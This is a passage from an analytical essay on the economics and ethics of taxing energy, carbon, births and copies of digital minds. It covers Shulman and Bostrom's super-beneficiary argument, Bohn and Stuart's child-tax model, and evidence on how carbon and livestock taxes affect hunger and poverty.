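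Under some tax theory, that would even be an advantage. In 1927 the economist Frank Ramsey worked out that the least wasteful way to raise a given sum is, roughly, to tax most heavily what people keep buying whatever the price. Applied without regard to who pays, his rule would put high taxes on food and heating and low ones on digital minds, which can run more slowly when money is short. Korinek and Lockwood expect Ramsey's approach to become more relevant if labour loses its importance, but their models also take account of how much each person needs the money. A dollar does more good for someone with $1,000 a year than for someone who is comfortable, so the tax can lower total well-being even if it wastes no money. Ramsey's rule also assumes that the buyer will still be alive next year, but in the earlier example, someone with less than $613 could not pay for the energy needed to stay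 alive.

### Well-being per kilowatt-hour

The second meaning of efficiency concerns how much well-being a being gets from resources, not harm. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient in this sense a super-beneficiary, and they argue that digital minds could be super-beneficiaries. They distinguish this from a super-patient, whose interests would count for more than a human's even if the benefit were the same size.

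Shulman and Bostrom argue that if two beings work in the same way and have the same conscious experience, it should not matter to their status that one is made of silicon. They add that digital minds could live well on virtual goods, without housing, transport or medicine. They conclude that if the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, there would be a powerful reason to favour the digital minds when energy is scarce.

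The third step is speed, since a fast digital mind could fit a thousand years of experience into one calendar year. The fourth is copying, so another mind could always benefit. Finally, designers could give digital minds better feelings than evolution gave people. An animal that stays in a fire can lose all its future offspring in seconds, while no single meal matters nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, an imbalance that digital minds need not have.

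Under strict utilitarianism, we should maximize total well-being. If a year of life for one kind of mind contains well-being w and uses resources c, the next unit of resources should go to whichever kind has the higher w/c. Normally this spreads resources around, because a tenth meal does someone less good than the first. But if minds can be copied, the next unit can always help create another mind, so the kind with the higher ratio gets everything. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this view implies people should hand over all their resources and "let humanity perish" once people are no longer useful, but they do not recommend doing so.

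Their example implies that a human year costs as much energy as 120 digital years. Whether that is realistic depends on how much energy counts as keeping a person alive:

| What counts as a person's energy | Watts per person | Watts per digital mind, at 120 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The body alone | 100 | 0.8 |
| A plain life on food grown from electricity | 700 | 5.8 |
| The world average | 2,310 | 19 |
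| The US average | 8,570 | 71 |

Today's virtual friends draw about 0.7 watts and meet even the strictest of these figures. An emulation that modelled every neuron's firing on JUPITER's hardware would draw 16 million watts and meet none of them. So the minds that use the least power are among those whose capacity for well-being is most doubtful, and the ones with the strongest claim to be like us use far more power than people do.

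Running a mind faster also adds less to the argument than it seems to, because each year of experience uses as much energy as before. Speed does let a single individual benefit from more resources, which matters to anyone who cares mainly about minds that already exist. Copying does the same for the group, but neither increases the well-being produced per kilowatt-hour.

### Replies to the utilitarian argument

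The most familiar reply to the efficiency argument appeals to rights. Many people think it is wrong to take someone's property because a third party would get more out of it, even if it would be generous for the owner to give it away. This argument protects people who own enough to live on, but it does less for people who depend on public payments. Digital minds could claim an equal right to those payments, which might then shrink below what a body needs.

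Humans might also claim special duties to one another. Governments already do far more for their own poor citizens than for poorer people abroad. Shulman and Bostrom warn that similar reasoning has excused terrible treatment of other groups, and ask whether favouring humans would be like racial supremacy. People's loyalties may not always favour humans, since someone may be closer to a digital assistant they have worked with for years than to a stranger on another continent.

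A different version puts existing people ahead of merely possible ones. If morality requires us to improve people's lives but not to create more happy people, nobody has a right to be created, and millions of copies that no one has made cannot outweigh a living person. This is a good objection to taking people's resources to create more minds, but it is much weaker once those minds exist. Few people accept the strict form of this view, because it would also leave us with no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Giving existing people some extra weight is easier to defend.

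Digital minds could produce more expected well-being per unit of energy than humans even if they are unlikely to be conscious. Suppose a digital year takes 1/120 of the energy of a human year, and would be as good if the mind were conscious and worth nothing otherwise. Digital minds would then come out ahead as long as the chance of consciousness was above 1 in 120, or 0.8 percent. But it does not follow that anyone should risk the lives of existing people on those odds. Shulman and Bostrom think it more plausible that moral uncertainty should lead us to reserve at least some resources for humans, even if we suspect that digital minds could make better use of them.

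The principle also threatens most digital minds. Nobody knows how well-being increases with the size of a mind. If it grows more slowly than energy use, the best use of energy is a vast number of tiny minds, and an emulation might be as wasteful as a body. If it grows faster, a few giant minds should get everything. It would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. Human-like digital minds that voted to take people's resources on these grounds would be accepting a principle that could also be used to take theirs.

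### A compromise, and how much energy it needs

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. To a utilitarian, the third option is about 99.99 percent as good as the second. To an ordinary person, they suggest, it could be at least 90 percent as good as the first, because digital minds would make the world much richer. They compare the third option to the way societies look after minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

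Reserving 0.01 percent of the world's energy supply for human bodies would be enough only in an enormous economy. Today, that share would give each person about a quarter of a watt, and a body needs 100 watts. To give everyone alive 700 watts from the same share, the world would need about 3,000 times as much energy as it uses now. If all of that energy turned to waste heat on Earth, it would release about 110 watts per square metre, which would cause about 29°C of warming according to Balbi and Lingam's simple formula. Nearly all the energy would therefore have to be used in space. Until the economy is that large, people would need a guaranteed minimum amount of energy instead of a fixed percentage.

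### A tax or a transfer?

Even someone who accepted the whole utilitarian argument would have little reason to choose a tax on each unit of energy. Shulman and Bostrom discuss transfer payments and property rights but never propose a charge per kilowatt-hour. Such a charge would also make digital minds more expensive to run. In the earlier example, the 5-cent tax cut the number of digital minds that a fixed budget could support by a third, but the number of people by only 6 percent.

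Suppose a person uses 2,000 watts and a hundred digital minds use 20 watts each. The tax takes $876 from the person and $876 from the digital minds together. If the government gives all $1,752 to the digital minds, they end up $876 ahead, the same as if it had taken $876 from the person and given it to them directly. But with the tax in place, that $876 pays for a year of running only 33 more digital minds, at $26.28 each, instead of 50 at $17.52 each. The digital minds benefit only from the transfer, and the tax reduces what the transfer can buy.

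Electricity that a person uses is unavailable to digital minds, but this does not justify a tax on efficiency grounds, because in a competitive market the person has already paid what the next buyer would have offered. If digital minds would benefit more from the electricity but cannot outbid the person, they have too little money. Giving them money would solve that, but a tax on everyone's electricity would not.

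A government would have to decide whose well-being counts, and how much, before it could set the size of the transfer. Korinek and Lockwood give the AI's well-being no weight in their model and recommend taxing the AI to support people. A strictly utilitarian government would count every mind's well-being equally, and if digital minds really were 120 times cheaper to keep, it would take everything from people. The two approaches differ on which minds count, and measuring energy use cannot settle that question.

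## Is a person's existence a cost imposed on others?

A tax on carbon or energy charges people for what they use. Some economists and philosophers want a second charge for bringing a new person into the world. They were writing about babies and climate change, and none of them discusses digital minds. A digital majority could still quote them in support of taxing human bodies, although their reasoning, applied consistently, puts the charge on copying digital minds.

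### A carbon levy on babies

Barry Walters, an obstetrician in Perth, proposed a "Baby Levy" in a letter to the Medical Journal of Australia (Walters and Egger 2007, *Personal carbon trading*). Families with more than a set number of children, perhaps two, would pay it on the principle that the polluter pays. Garry Egger, whose article had prompted the letter, agreed in his reply and asked why people now spoke of population control only in whispers.

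Walters based the levy on the cost of planting trees. An average Australian emitted about 17 tonnes of CO2 a year and a hectare of mature forest absorbs about 6, so offsetting one person takes almost 3 hectares. Walters raised this to 4 because trees need time to grow and some burn or die. Buying and planting the land would cost at least A$5,000 at birth, and maintaining it would cost another A$400 to A$800 a year for the child's whole life. Over 80 years, the total would be between A$37,000 and A$69,000. People who used contraceptives and the doctors who prescribed them would earn carbon credits.

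Public reaction to the levy was hostile. *From Baby Bonus to Breathing Tax*, a partly sympathetic comment piece on the Australian news site New Matilda, reports that one newspaper reader called the idea an indictment of academia. A campaigner for the Australian Family Association suggested that professors with silly ideas should pay carbon tax on their own hot air. The government was then paying parents $4,187 for each baby and planned to raise this to $5,000, so the levy would have taken back the whole bonus.

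Calling Walters's levy a breathing tax was unfair, though he invited the label by listing breath among a baby's emissions. Breathing adds almost nothing to the total. The levy's worse faults were that parents would pay as much for a child who grew up to cycle everywhere as for one who flew every week, and would pay nothing for their first two children, although those children emit as much as the third. A tax on emissions would fix both problems.

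### Incentives for smaller families

The philosophers Hickey, Rieder and Earl (2016) argue in *Population Engineering and the Fight against Climate Change* that planned cuts in emissions may fall short unless governments also try to slow population growth. They cite a study estimating that if women had, on average, half a child fewer than in the UN's middle projection, emissions would be 5.1 billion tonnes of carbon a year lower by 2100. That is about half of what the world emitted in 2013.

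Paul Murtaugh and Michael Schlax assigned each parent half of a child's emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's, and so on. If emissions per person never fell, one extra child could add 9,441 tonnes to a parent's total, several times what the parent emits in a lifetime. The total has no natural limit. In a population that replaces itself, the child has two children, counted at a quarter each, and four grandchildren, at an eighth each, so every generation adds another half of a lifetime's emissions. Descendants are also responsible for their own emissions, so everyone's totals add up to far more carbon than people release. The method may help someone think about having a child, but it would be a poor basis for a tax.

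Hickey and colleagues sort policies by the risk of coercion. They consider better schooling and health care for women obligatory in any case, and they reject forced sterilisation and forced abortion. They defend two kinds of policy between these extremes: persuasion, such as television dramas that portray small families favourably, and financial incentives. Their slogan is "carrots for the poor, sticks for the rich". A poor woman might receive money for filling a prescription for birth control, while wealthier parents might lose tax credits or pay a tax on each additional child, at a rate that rises with their income.

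Hickey and colleagues set limits on their proposals in response to past abuses. India rewarded intermediaries for recruiting people for sterilisation, and thousands underwent it without informed consent. In the 1970s Singapore raised hospital fees for each further child, which hurt poor mothers and hardly affected rich ones. Hickey and colleagues would therefore deal directly with prospective parents, be open about aims and results, and avoid taking money that a poorer family would have spent on its children. They describe this as an outline for further work and do not recommend a policy.

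Some proposed climate taxes would charge the rich more because wealth is a fairly reliable guide to emissions. A government of digital minds could use having a body as the guide instead, since a body currently causes far more emissions than a virtual friend does.

### Why an emissions tax might not be enough

The economist Jon Harford argued in *The Ultimate Externality* (1998) that efficiency requires a tax at birth as well as pollution taxes throughout life, though this may look like charging twice. The birth tax equals the present value of the pollution taxes that the child and all later descendants will pay, meaning the sum that would cover those payments if invested today. For the carbon tax of $1,324 a year in the earlier example, 80 years of payments have a present value of about $32,000 at 4 percent interest, or about $5,000 with clean power. Both figures leave out the child's descendants.

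Bohn and Stuart (2015), in *Calculation of a Population Externality*, explain the reasoning with a model of an economy that makes goods from labour and emissions. The government caps total emissions at E, auctions permits for that amount, and pays the revenue to everyone in equal shares. (A tax that held emissions at the same level would have the same effect.) With N people, emissions per person are e = E/N. The permit price, p, is the amount that one more unit of emissions would add to output. Each person's income is

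income = w + p × e

where w is the wage and p × e is an equal share of the permit revenue.

One more person raises output by the wage, w, because competition sets the wage at what one more worker adds to output. But the newcomer receives w plus an equal share of the carbon revenue, p × e, so other people lose p × e in total. They lose it because more people share the same revenue or, in physical terms, because each of them can emit a little less. The newcomer pays for their emissions through the price of goods, but gets that money back through the equal payment. Parents ignore this cost because it falls on other families' children.

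The corrective tax on a child adds up the same loss for every later generation. When the population is steady, it is

tax = (β + β² + β³ + …) × p × e

where β is the weight parents give to a child's welfare compared with their own.

This depends on several assumptions. Each generation lasts 30 years, and parents care about their own consumption, how many children they have and how well those children live. Emissions do no damage below a critical level, but if they pass it, the next generation loses all its output. The best climate policy is therefore a fixed cap. People affect one another only through emissions. An outcome counts as efficient if nobody now living could be made better off, so a child's own interest in being born matters only as far as the parents care about it.

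### How large the tax would be

In the base case, the long-run tax for each child is 21.1 percent of an adult's income. By then, permit revenue has reached 36.5 percent of output. Bohn and Stuart's other numbers imply that β is about a third, so the series in the formula adds up to about a half. Half of 36.5 percent, adjusted for economic growth, is 21.1 percent.

An American adult with an income of $48,000 a year would pay a child tax of about $10,000 a year for 30 years. Raising the child already costs about $13,000 a year in money and lost earnings. A couple would split the tax, and because the government returns the revenue in equal shares, a family of average size would break even. The tax starts at 11.0 percent when the cap takes effect and rises over several generations. An earlier draft, Stuart and Bohn (2011), *Global Warming and the Population Externality*, had the same long-run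 figure but started at 5 percent. Without any child tax, the long-run population would be almost four times the size Bohn and Stuart calculate as best.

The tax changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Long-run tax per child, as a share of income |
|---|---|
| Base case | 21.1% |
| Money has little influence on how many children people have | 95.7% |
| Parents care more about the number of children than about how well each one lives | 6.8% |
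| A 25 percent cut in emissions costs 2 percent of output instead of 3 | 18.0% |
| The population would be stable without any policy | 5.1% |
| An economy with no emissions could produce 60 percent of normal output | 0 |

*Figures from Bohn and Stuart. The last row also uses a different formula for the cost of cutting emissions.*

The last row shows how much the child tax depends on clean technology. In the base case, an economy without emissions produces nothing, so a growing population competes for permits forever. If it could produce more than about half of normal output, the tax would eventually fall to zero. At 60 percent, the tax would peak at almost 10 percent of income before falling. Bohn and Stuart mention that David Kelly and Charles Kolstad had earlier put the cost of an extra child at only $200 to $800. Kelly and Kolstad in effect assumed that an emission-free economy would produce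 93 percent of normal output and that population growth would slow by itself. France's nuclear plants already keep its emissions well below Germany's, so the base case is probably too pessimistic about clean energy.

It also assumes that, without a cap, the population would grow 1.4 percent a year, the average from 1990 to 2005. Two-thirds of people now live in countries where women have too few children to replace the population. The row that assumes a stable population, which gives 5.1 percent, is closer to current conditions.

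### What a child tax misses

*No, a child tax is not like a carbon tax* (2016), published by the American think tank R Street, replied to Rieder's proposal to penalise new parents. A carbon tax gives people a reason to invent and buy cleaner products, and a child tax doesn't. Having one fewer child might take a car off the road in 2032, but it doesn't affect whether the remaining cars run on petrol. Parents may also spend the money they save on something else that emits carbon, such as a flight to Tahiti. This is a good argument against Walters, who proposed a levy on children without a general tax on emissions, but it is weaker against Bohn and Stuart, who would have both.

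People also benefit one another. Bohn and Stuart note that a larger population may produce more knowledge that everyone can use, and that each new worker helps pay the pensions of the older generation. They calculate only the harm from emissions and accept that a full account might look very different. If the benefits were larger than the harm, the same theory would recommend a subsidy for having children, which many governments already pay.

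*Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025) compares a future in which the world's population shrinks, as demographers expect, with one in which birth rates in every country immediately rise to at least replacement level and the population settles above today's. By 2200 the two populations differ by billions, but the temperatures differ by less than 0.1°C, even though the paper assumes emissions fall so slowly that the world eventually warms by more than 4°C.

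A rise in births would add little to total carbon emissions if emissions per person fall steadily, because the extra people arrive gradually. Suppose the population is shrinking by 0.2 percent a year and a rise in births stops the decline. After 50 years there are only 10 percent more people than there would have been. If emissions per person fall by 1.8 percent a year, each person emits much less by then, and the change adds about five years' worth of today's emissions to a total of about a hundred years' worth, half of which people have already released. The extra people also have ideas that make everyone more productive. Income per person is lower for some decades, while the additional children are too young to work, and higher after that. If people later learn to remove carbon from the air cheaply, a larger population could share the cost of doing so and might end up with a cooler planet.

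Gerlagh, Lupi and Galeotti (2023), in *Fertility and climate change*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They attribute three-quarters of the growth in emissions since 1970 to population growth. In their model, the best policy combines a carbon tax with a charge of about €22,000 per child. If governments cannot tax carbon, the charge rises to €88,000. At 140 million births a year, the €22,000 charge would come to about €3 trillion, or 3.5 percent of world output. A carbon tax alone makes the population problem worse, because it lowers incomes and poorer parents in the model have more children. The population then peaks at 14.6 billion, compared with 11.6 billion under the best policy.

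Gerlagh and colleagues do not expect governments to charge parents for having children. Their "fertility cost" also represents measures such as girls' schooling and better careers for women. In an earlier version of the paper, *Family Planning and Climate Change* (2018), Gerlagh, Lupi and Galeotti wrote that a proposal for a birth tax was not easy to imagine.

Budolfson and colleagues object that their scenarios for 2060 range from 8 to 12 billion people, while the UN is 95 percent confident that the number will be between 9.7 and 10.7 billion. The criticism is strong because people already alive will make up much of the population in 2060. It also weakens the case made by Hickey and colleagues, because a large cut in yearly emissions by 2100 may come too late to make much difference to total emissions.

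The temperature result does not directly refute Bohn and Stuart, because under a cap that holds, extra people cause no extra warming. The harm is that everyone can emit less. This argument also weakens over time, since permits are worth little once people hardly need them. But Bohn and Stuart's reasoning applies to anything in fixed supply whose revenue people share equally, including land, and land is harder to replace with technology than coal is.

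### Charging for copies

These economists identify two decisions that affect others: how much to emit and how many children to have. Each decision needs its own price. The algebra doesn't depend on what a person is made of, so it can be extended to digital minds, though these economists don't do so. In a society of people and digital minds, the decisions would be how much of a resource to use and how many new minds to create. Everyone would pay a corrective tax, at the same rate, on the harm from each unit of the resource they use, and there would be a separate charge for creating a new mind.

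The retired woman from the opening example would owe only the tax on harm. She is already alive, so a yearly tax on her for existing could not change her parents' decision to have her, and the theory of corrective taxes could not justify it.

If the tax rate matches the harm, a newcomer's taxes cover the damage they do, and the cost that remains is their dividend, the equal payment each person receives from the common pool. That cost is the same for a baby and a digital copy. Harford's formula bases the charge on creation on the taxes the new person will pay, which works only if everyone is alike, so that each person pays as much into the pool as they take out. In the earlier example, a human pays a hundred times as much energy tax as a digital mind, so a digital majority using the formula might wrongly conclude that parents should pay a hundred times as much for a baby as an operator pays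 for a copy.

The right charge is therefore the present value of the dividends the newcomer will collect. At 4 percent interest, this is 25 times the yearly dividend for a digital mind that runs forever, 24 times for a person who lives to 80, and one week's dividend for a copy that runs for a week. The government could instead collect the charge over time, by making whoever created the copy pay into the pool as much as the copy takes out. The creator would then in effect fund the copy's income, and nobody else would lose.

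Parents would owe this charge too, so it would fall mainly on copying only if operators made copies faster than people had children. Shiller's median forecast of billions of digital minds by 2050 implies at least as many new digital minds each year as human births, and Hanson's monthly doubling implies far more. Only digital minds with a legal claim on the pool would count.

The case for charging is stronger for copies of digital minds than for children. Operators could double the number of digital minds in a day, but a change in birth rates takes decades to affect the size of a human population much, which is why Budolfson and colleagues find such small effects. Copies would also dilute the shares of living people immediately. Children dilute other people's shares only in the next generation, so in Bohn and Stuart's model, people now alive lose only if parents care about their children.

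### Where the inference could fail

The argument depends on a shared pool. If the law gives a copy no dividend, its arrival doesn't reduce anyone else's, so there is nothing to charge for. Bohn and Stuart add that the harm would disappear if the government turned the permit revenue into permanent private property, because each family would then divide its own share among its own children without reducing other families' shares. Similarly, a digital mind could split its share with its copies, much as Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who create copies might share one vote with them. No tax would then be necessary. However, Bohn and Stuart point out that a later government can always take away "permanent" rights. A majority made up of copies would have the votes to do this and a reason to want it.

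The efficiency argument also leaves out much of what people might lose. Extra digital minds would raise rents and lower wages, but landowners and employers would gain what tenants and workers lost. Economists do not count this transfer as an external cost, so it does not justify a corrective charge. A person with no land and no savings could still lose everything. Protecting that person would have to be justified on grounds of fairness, and a charge equal to the dividend might be far too small to do it.

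Copies might also do others more good than harm. If each one produced ideas worth more than its dividend, the theory would imply that copies should be subsidised. A thousand copies of one engineer might have fewer new ideas than a thousand different engineers, but nobody has measured this.

The answer also depends on whose welfare counts. Bohn and Stuart count only people who are already alive. A new copy joins that group as soon as it starts running, so its interests count in every later decision about the charge. Someone who also gives weight to minds that do not exist yet, as a strict utilitarian does, might want to pay operators to create more minds.

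Finally, a digital majority would decide what counts as creating a mind. It could classify copies as backups or upgrades, exempt them, and charge only for births. It might even keep returning the revenue to everyone in equal shares. When everyone is human, a family of average size breaks even under that rule. But if digital minds outnumbered people a hundred to one, they would receive 99 percent of the money, and parents would get almost none of it back. A high enough charge would then shrink the human population over a few generations without taxing anyone for being alive.

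## What have taxes on carbon, food and livestock done to people's basic needs?

Many governments have taxed heating fuel, and Denmark plans to tax farmers on the gases their animals give off, but no government has taxed people for having bodies. Economists have modelled a worldwide carbon tax that raises the price of food. In all these cases, only humans pay, so the evidence is mainly about what happens when a uniform tax falls on a need that people cannot reduce.

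### A worldwide carbon tax and hunger

The best-known estimate comes from Hasegawa, Fujimori and colleagues (2018), in *Risk of increased food insecurity under stringent global climate change mitigation policy*. They ran eight models of world farming up to 2050 under two scenarios. In one, governments do nothing more about the climate and the world warms by 2.7°C by 2100. In the other, a single carbon price on every country and sector, including farms and forests, holds warming to about 2°C. The study compared both with a baseline in which today's climate continues.

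The tax makes food more expensive in three ways. Farmers pay for the methane from their cattle and rice fields and the nitrous oxide from their fertiliser. Clearing new fields costs more, which pushes up the rent on existing ones. Fossil fuel also costs more, so energy companies want crops to burn and compete with food growers for land.

Hasegawa and colleagues used each model's average calorie supply per person, and an assumed spread of diets within each country, to estimate how many people were at risk of hunger. They counted people as at risk if, for more than a year, their calorie supply was below the minimum their bodies need. That minimum is the same kind of quantity as the fixed m in the earlier demand function. The hunger figures exclude one of the eight models because it assumes people eat the same amount whatever food costs.

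| Change from the baseline in 2050 | Warming, no new policy | Carbon tax, with the warming that remains |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk of hunger | +24 million (2 to 56) | +78 million (0 to 170) |
| Calories available per person per day | −45 (2 to 68) | −110 (8 to 170) |

*Figures from Hasegawa and colleagues for a middle path of population and income growth. The ranges show how far the models differ.*

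*Global carbon tax in isolation could 'exacerbate food insecurity by 2050'* (Dunne, 2018) attributes 45 million of the 78 million to the tax itself. The number of people at risk rises by 12 million in Sub-Saharan Africa and 16 million in South Asia, though PEER's *Global food security requires a careful design of emission mitigation policies* gives 11 million for South Asia. Together the two regions would have about 60 percent of all the people at risk.

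In most of the models, people in poor regions also cut back on food more sharply than people in rich regions when prices rise. Ricardo's remark that everyone wants a definite quantity of corn holds for people who can pay for it. According to Dunne, the world's lowest earners spend 60 to 80 percent of their income on food, so when food prices rise they have little else to cut and eat less.

Hasegawa and colleagues warn against treating this as a reason to leave emissions alone. The harm depends on a uniform tax without accompanying policies, and in most of the models the revenue doesn't properly reach the people the tax hurts. They suggest spending it on food aid and on helping poor farmers produce more with fewer emissions. They are wary of exempting whole regions or sectors, because earlier research found that this forces much larger and costlier cuts on everyone else and can put the 2°C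 goal out of reach.

Outside researchers made the same point more strongly. Christoph Bertram of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research told Dunne that the result depends on the blanket tax, and that a lower price on land-use emissions or a shift to healthier diets could even lower food prices. Tim Benton of the University of Leeds said that refusing to cut emissions because some people would lose is self-destructive, since climate change will hurt a growing share of people over time. The comparison stops in 2050, but the two futures would continue to diverge long after that.

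### What later models found

A second team, led by Shinichiro Fujimori, one of the designers of the 2018 study, used six models to separate the causes. It estimated that 79.4 million more people would be at risk of hunger in 2050, as Viglione (2022) reports in *Using land to tackle climate change could have ‘adverse impacts’*. The tax on methane and nitrous oxide accounts for 26.7 million of them and energy crops for 10.8 million. Tree planting accounts for the most, 41.9 million, because landowners earn money under the carbon price for growing forest on land that could grow food. Fujimori had expected energy crops to do the most damage and was "really shocked". The total would be 61 million if incomes grow fast and populations slowly, and almost 360 million if the reverse happens.

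So a charge on something other than food can still make people hungry if it makes another use of the land more profitable than growing food, as in the earlier example of solar panels replacing wheat.

The newest comparison, *Ozone pollution reduction partially offsets the negative impact of climate change mitigation* by Xia, Hasegawa and colleagues, examines the stricter limit of 1.5°C. The paper projects that by 2050 warming puts 7.5 million more people at risk of hunger, while the policies to prevent it put 61 million more at risk, with estimates ranging from 5 to 93 million across models. Cutting emissions also reduces ground-level ozone, which stunts crops. The better harvests lower the total by 8.4 million people, or about 15 percent of the harm.

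These increases are relative to a future without the tax, in which Xia and colleagues expect 334 million people to be at risk of hunger in 2050, down from roughly 720 million in 2020, mainly because incomes in poorer countries grow. With the tax, and after the gain from cleaner air, the figure would be about 390 million, so hunger would still fall by almost half, but more slowly than without the tax.

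The models' results differ partly because they tax different things. One model applies the carbon price only to CO2 from fossil fuels, which limits the effect on food. Models that also charge for farming and land use show a closer link between the tax and what people eat. In at least one of these, MAGNET, the tax is $100 a tonne, and Xia and colleagues say the revenue goes back to households as a lump sum. The hunger estimate probably understates what a well-aimed payment could do, because it starts from a country's average diet and cannot track money going to the poorest families.

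Price forecasts are just as uncertain. *Trade-offs in land-based carbon removal measures under 1.5 °C and 2 °C* projects that staple crops will cost between 2 and 28 percent more by 2050, depending mostly on how strongly governments reward storing carbon in land. Shoppers may notice less of this increase as they get richer. *Future food prices will become less sensitive to agricultural market prices* finds that people in growing economies spend a larger share of their food money on services such as processing and catering, so the farm's share of the price shrinks. This does not protect people who buy unprocessed staples such as maize and cook them at home.

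### When the revenue goes back

*Combining ambitious climate policies with efforts to eradicate poverty* (Soergel, Kriegler and colleagues, 2021) projects that, without climate policy, about 350 million people would live in extreme poverty in 2030, then defined as less than $1.90 a day. A carbon price strict enough to limit warming to 1.5°C would add 50 million if the revenue left inequality unchanged. If each country instead paid the revenue out equally to everyone, the total would be 6 million lower than with no climate policy.

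The payment works because rich people emit more than poor people and so pay more of the tax. It works less well where nearly everyone is poor. In Sub-Saharan Africa, Soergel and colleagues found 30 million more people in extreme poverty without the payment and still about 10 million more with it, because energy emissions there are low and taxing them raises little money. Sending the region 5 percent of the carbon revenue from rich countries would more than offset the remaining increase.

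Zhao, Fujimori and colleagues (2025), in *The multi-faceted global poverty and income inequality landscape in a decarbonizing world*, repeated the exercise with two models and a slightly higher poverty line. When governments returned revenue in proportion to income, 122 million more people fell into extreme poverty by 2030 in one model and 42 million in the other. Equal payments reversed this, and they also reversed who lost most within a typical country:

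| How the revenue is returned | Poorest tenth | Richest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to income | −12.1% (−8.7%) | −3.7% (−1.9%) |
| Equally to each person | +9.7% (+8.0%) | −14.7% (−8.5%) |

*Change in household consumption in 2030, from Zhao and colleagues. The second model's results are in brackets.*

Food was the exception. Zhao and colleagues also counted people who could not afford enough calories after paying for their other necessities. With revenue returned in proportion to income, the tax raised this number by 452 million in one model and 250 million in the other. Equal payments reduced these increases only a little, because people spend only part of the money on food, food costs more, and some of the hungriest countries, such as Nigeria, collect little carbon revenue per person. Poverty measured in dollars can therefore fall even as fewer people can afford enough food.

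The payments also run out as emissions fall. Soergel and colleagues assume that the world stops adding CO2 to the air around 2050. By then there is little left to tax, and even with equal payments about 30 million more people are in extreme poverty than without the policy. *The Equity and Efficiency of Carbon Taxation*, which compares four models, finds that equal payments usually help the poor more than cuts in labour taxes do, but that this help also fades as emissions disappear. A tax on land would not have this problem, because the amount of land does not shrink.

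Besides cash payments, governments could protect poor people by changing the food system. Bodirsky, Beier and colleagues (2025) modelled 23 such changes in *A food system transformation pathway reconciles 1.5 °C global warming*, including less waste, different diets and a minimum wage. In the model, every measure had drawbacks by itself, but the full package cancelled the extra poverty that environmental protection would otherwise cause. Governments would have to do much more to carry out the package than to introduce a tax.

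### Who pays in rich and poor countries

A tax is regressive if it takes a larger share of income from poor people than from rich ones, and progressive if it does the opposite. Linden, O'Donoghue and Sologon (2026), in *Modelling Distributional Impacts of Carbon Taxation*, gathered 217 estimates for 71 countries from models based on household surveys. Carbon taxes were regressive in about 62 percent of the estimates, before counting what governments do with the revenue. They were progressive in 44 percent of the estimates for developing countries and 24 percent of those for developed ones.

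The usual explanation is that the share of income spent on energy first rises and then falls as people get richer. The poorest people in a poor country burn wood and own no car, so a fuel tax mostly misses them. In a rich country almost everyone heats a home, and the bill takes the largest share of income from the poorest. Elgouacem, Immervoll and colleagues, writing for the OECD, report that before the pandemic the poorest tenth of households in Poland and Türkiye spent over a fifth of their income on energy, 3 to 10 times the richest tenth's share. In Mexico, richer households spent the larger share.

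A progressive carbon tax can still hurt poor people. idw's *Climate policy reduces inequality in lower-income countries* (2018), a press release on research led by Ira Dorband, says that a tax of $30 a tonne would cost the poorest group in most low-income countries up to 2.5 percent of their disposable income. Richer people there may lose more, but they would not have to eat less.

The 62 percent is a share of published estimates and doesn't measure how large the burdens are. It also depends on the studies' methods. The work that Linden and colleagues collected includes both regressive and progressive results for France. Taxing the emissions in imported goods makes a regressive result much less likely. In many studies, so does comparing the tax with what people spend instead of their income, because students and pensioners often have low incomes for a while and live partly on savings. The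 retired woman in the opening example would look less burdened by that measure, but she would still have to pay the same tax this year.

FREE Policy Briefs describes research showing that Sweden's carbon tax, measured against annual income, became steadily more regressive as incomes grew more unequal, though it looked progressive in several years when measured against spending. If the link with inequality is causal, much wider income gaps in the future would make the tax more regressive even if its rate stayed the same.

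Missbach and Steckel (2026), in *The heterogeneous effects of climate policy on households*, used data on 1.7 million households in 88 countries and concluded that income is usually a poor guide to what climate policy costs a household. An earlier version, *Compensation Design for Carbon Pricing with Horizontal Heterogeneity*, found that these costs generally differ more among households with similar incomes than between rich and poor. Two families with the same income can face very different bills because one heats with gas and drives to work. A payment that covers the average loss will therefore leave many people short.

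### Taxing the emissions of livestock

Farm animals are the only living bodies whose emissions a government has firm plans to tax. Denmark's tax is due to start in 2030 and covers livestock, including cattle, pigs and sheep. The rate starts at 300 kroner (about $43) per tonne of CO2 equivalent and rises to 750 kroner in 2035. Farmers get a deduction worth 60 percent of the average emissions for each type of animal, so the owner of an average animal pays 120 kroner a tonne at first and 300 from 2035.

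A typical Danish dairy cow causes about 5.6 tonnes of emissions a year. The farmer would pay 672 kroner (about $96) for the cow in 2030 and 1,680 kroner a year from 2035. Without the deduction, the 2035 charge would be 4,200 kroner. A cow gives roughly 10,000 litres of milk a year, so even if the farmer passed on the whole 2030 charge, a litre would cost about one US cent more. This is a far smaller effect than the taxes have in the hunger models.

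Even with the deduction, a farmer who cuts a cow's emissions by a tonne, perhaps with a feed additive that suppresses methane, saves the full 300 kroner, so the incentive to cut remains. But the deduction departs from the principle of corrective taxation that every tonne should cost its emitter the same, since Danish factories outside the EU's carbon market are due to pay 750 kroner a tonne by 2030.

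The exemption comes from the plan the government agreed in 2024 with the main farming organisation, the food workers' union, industry, local councils and the largest conservation society. An expert group had earlier modelled a version that charged farms the full 750 kroner. The agreement instead had the lower rates and the deduction, returned the first two years' revenue to farming, and provided billions of kroner to turn fields into forest and wetland. Farmers are a small part of the Danish electorate, but they won good terms because they were organised and the state wanted their land.

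New Zealand's farmers defeated a planned levy on their emissions. Agriculture causes about half of the country's emissions, and in 2019 the government agreed to let farming bodies and Māori groups help design a price on farm emissions. The partnership proposed a levy paid farm by farm, which the government planned to start in 2025. Farmers protested, and in 2024 a new government, elected the year before, dissolved the partnership and took farming out of the emissions trading law. In October 2025 it ruled out any tax on farm methane and loosened the methane target for 2050.

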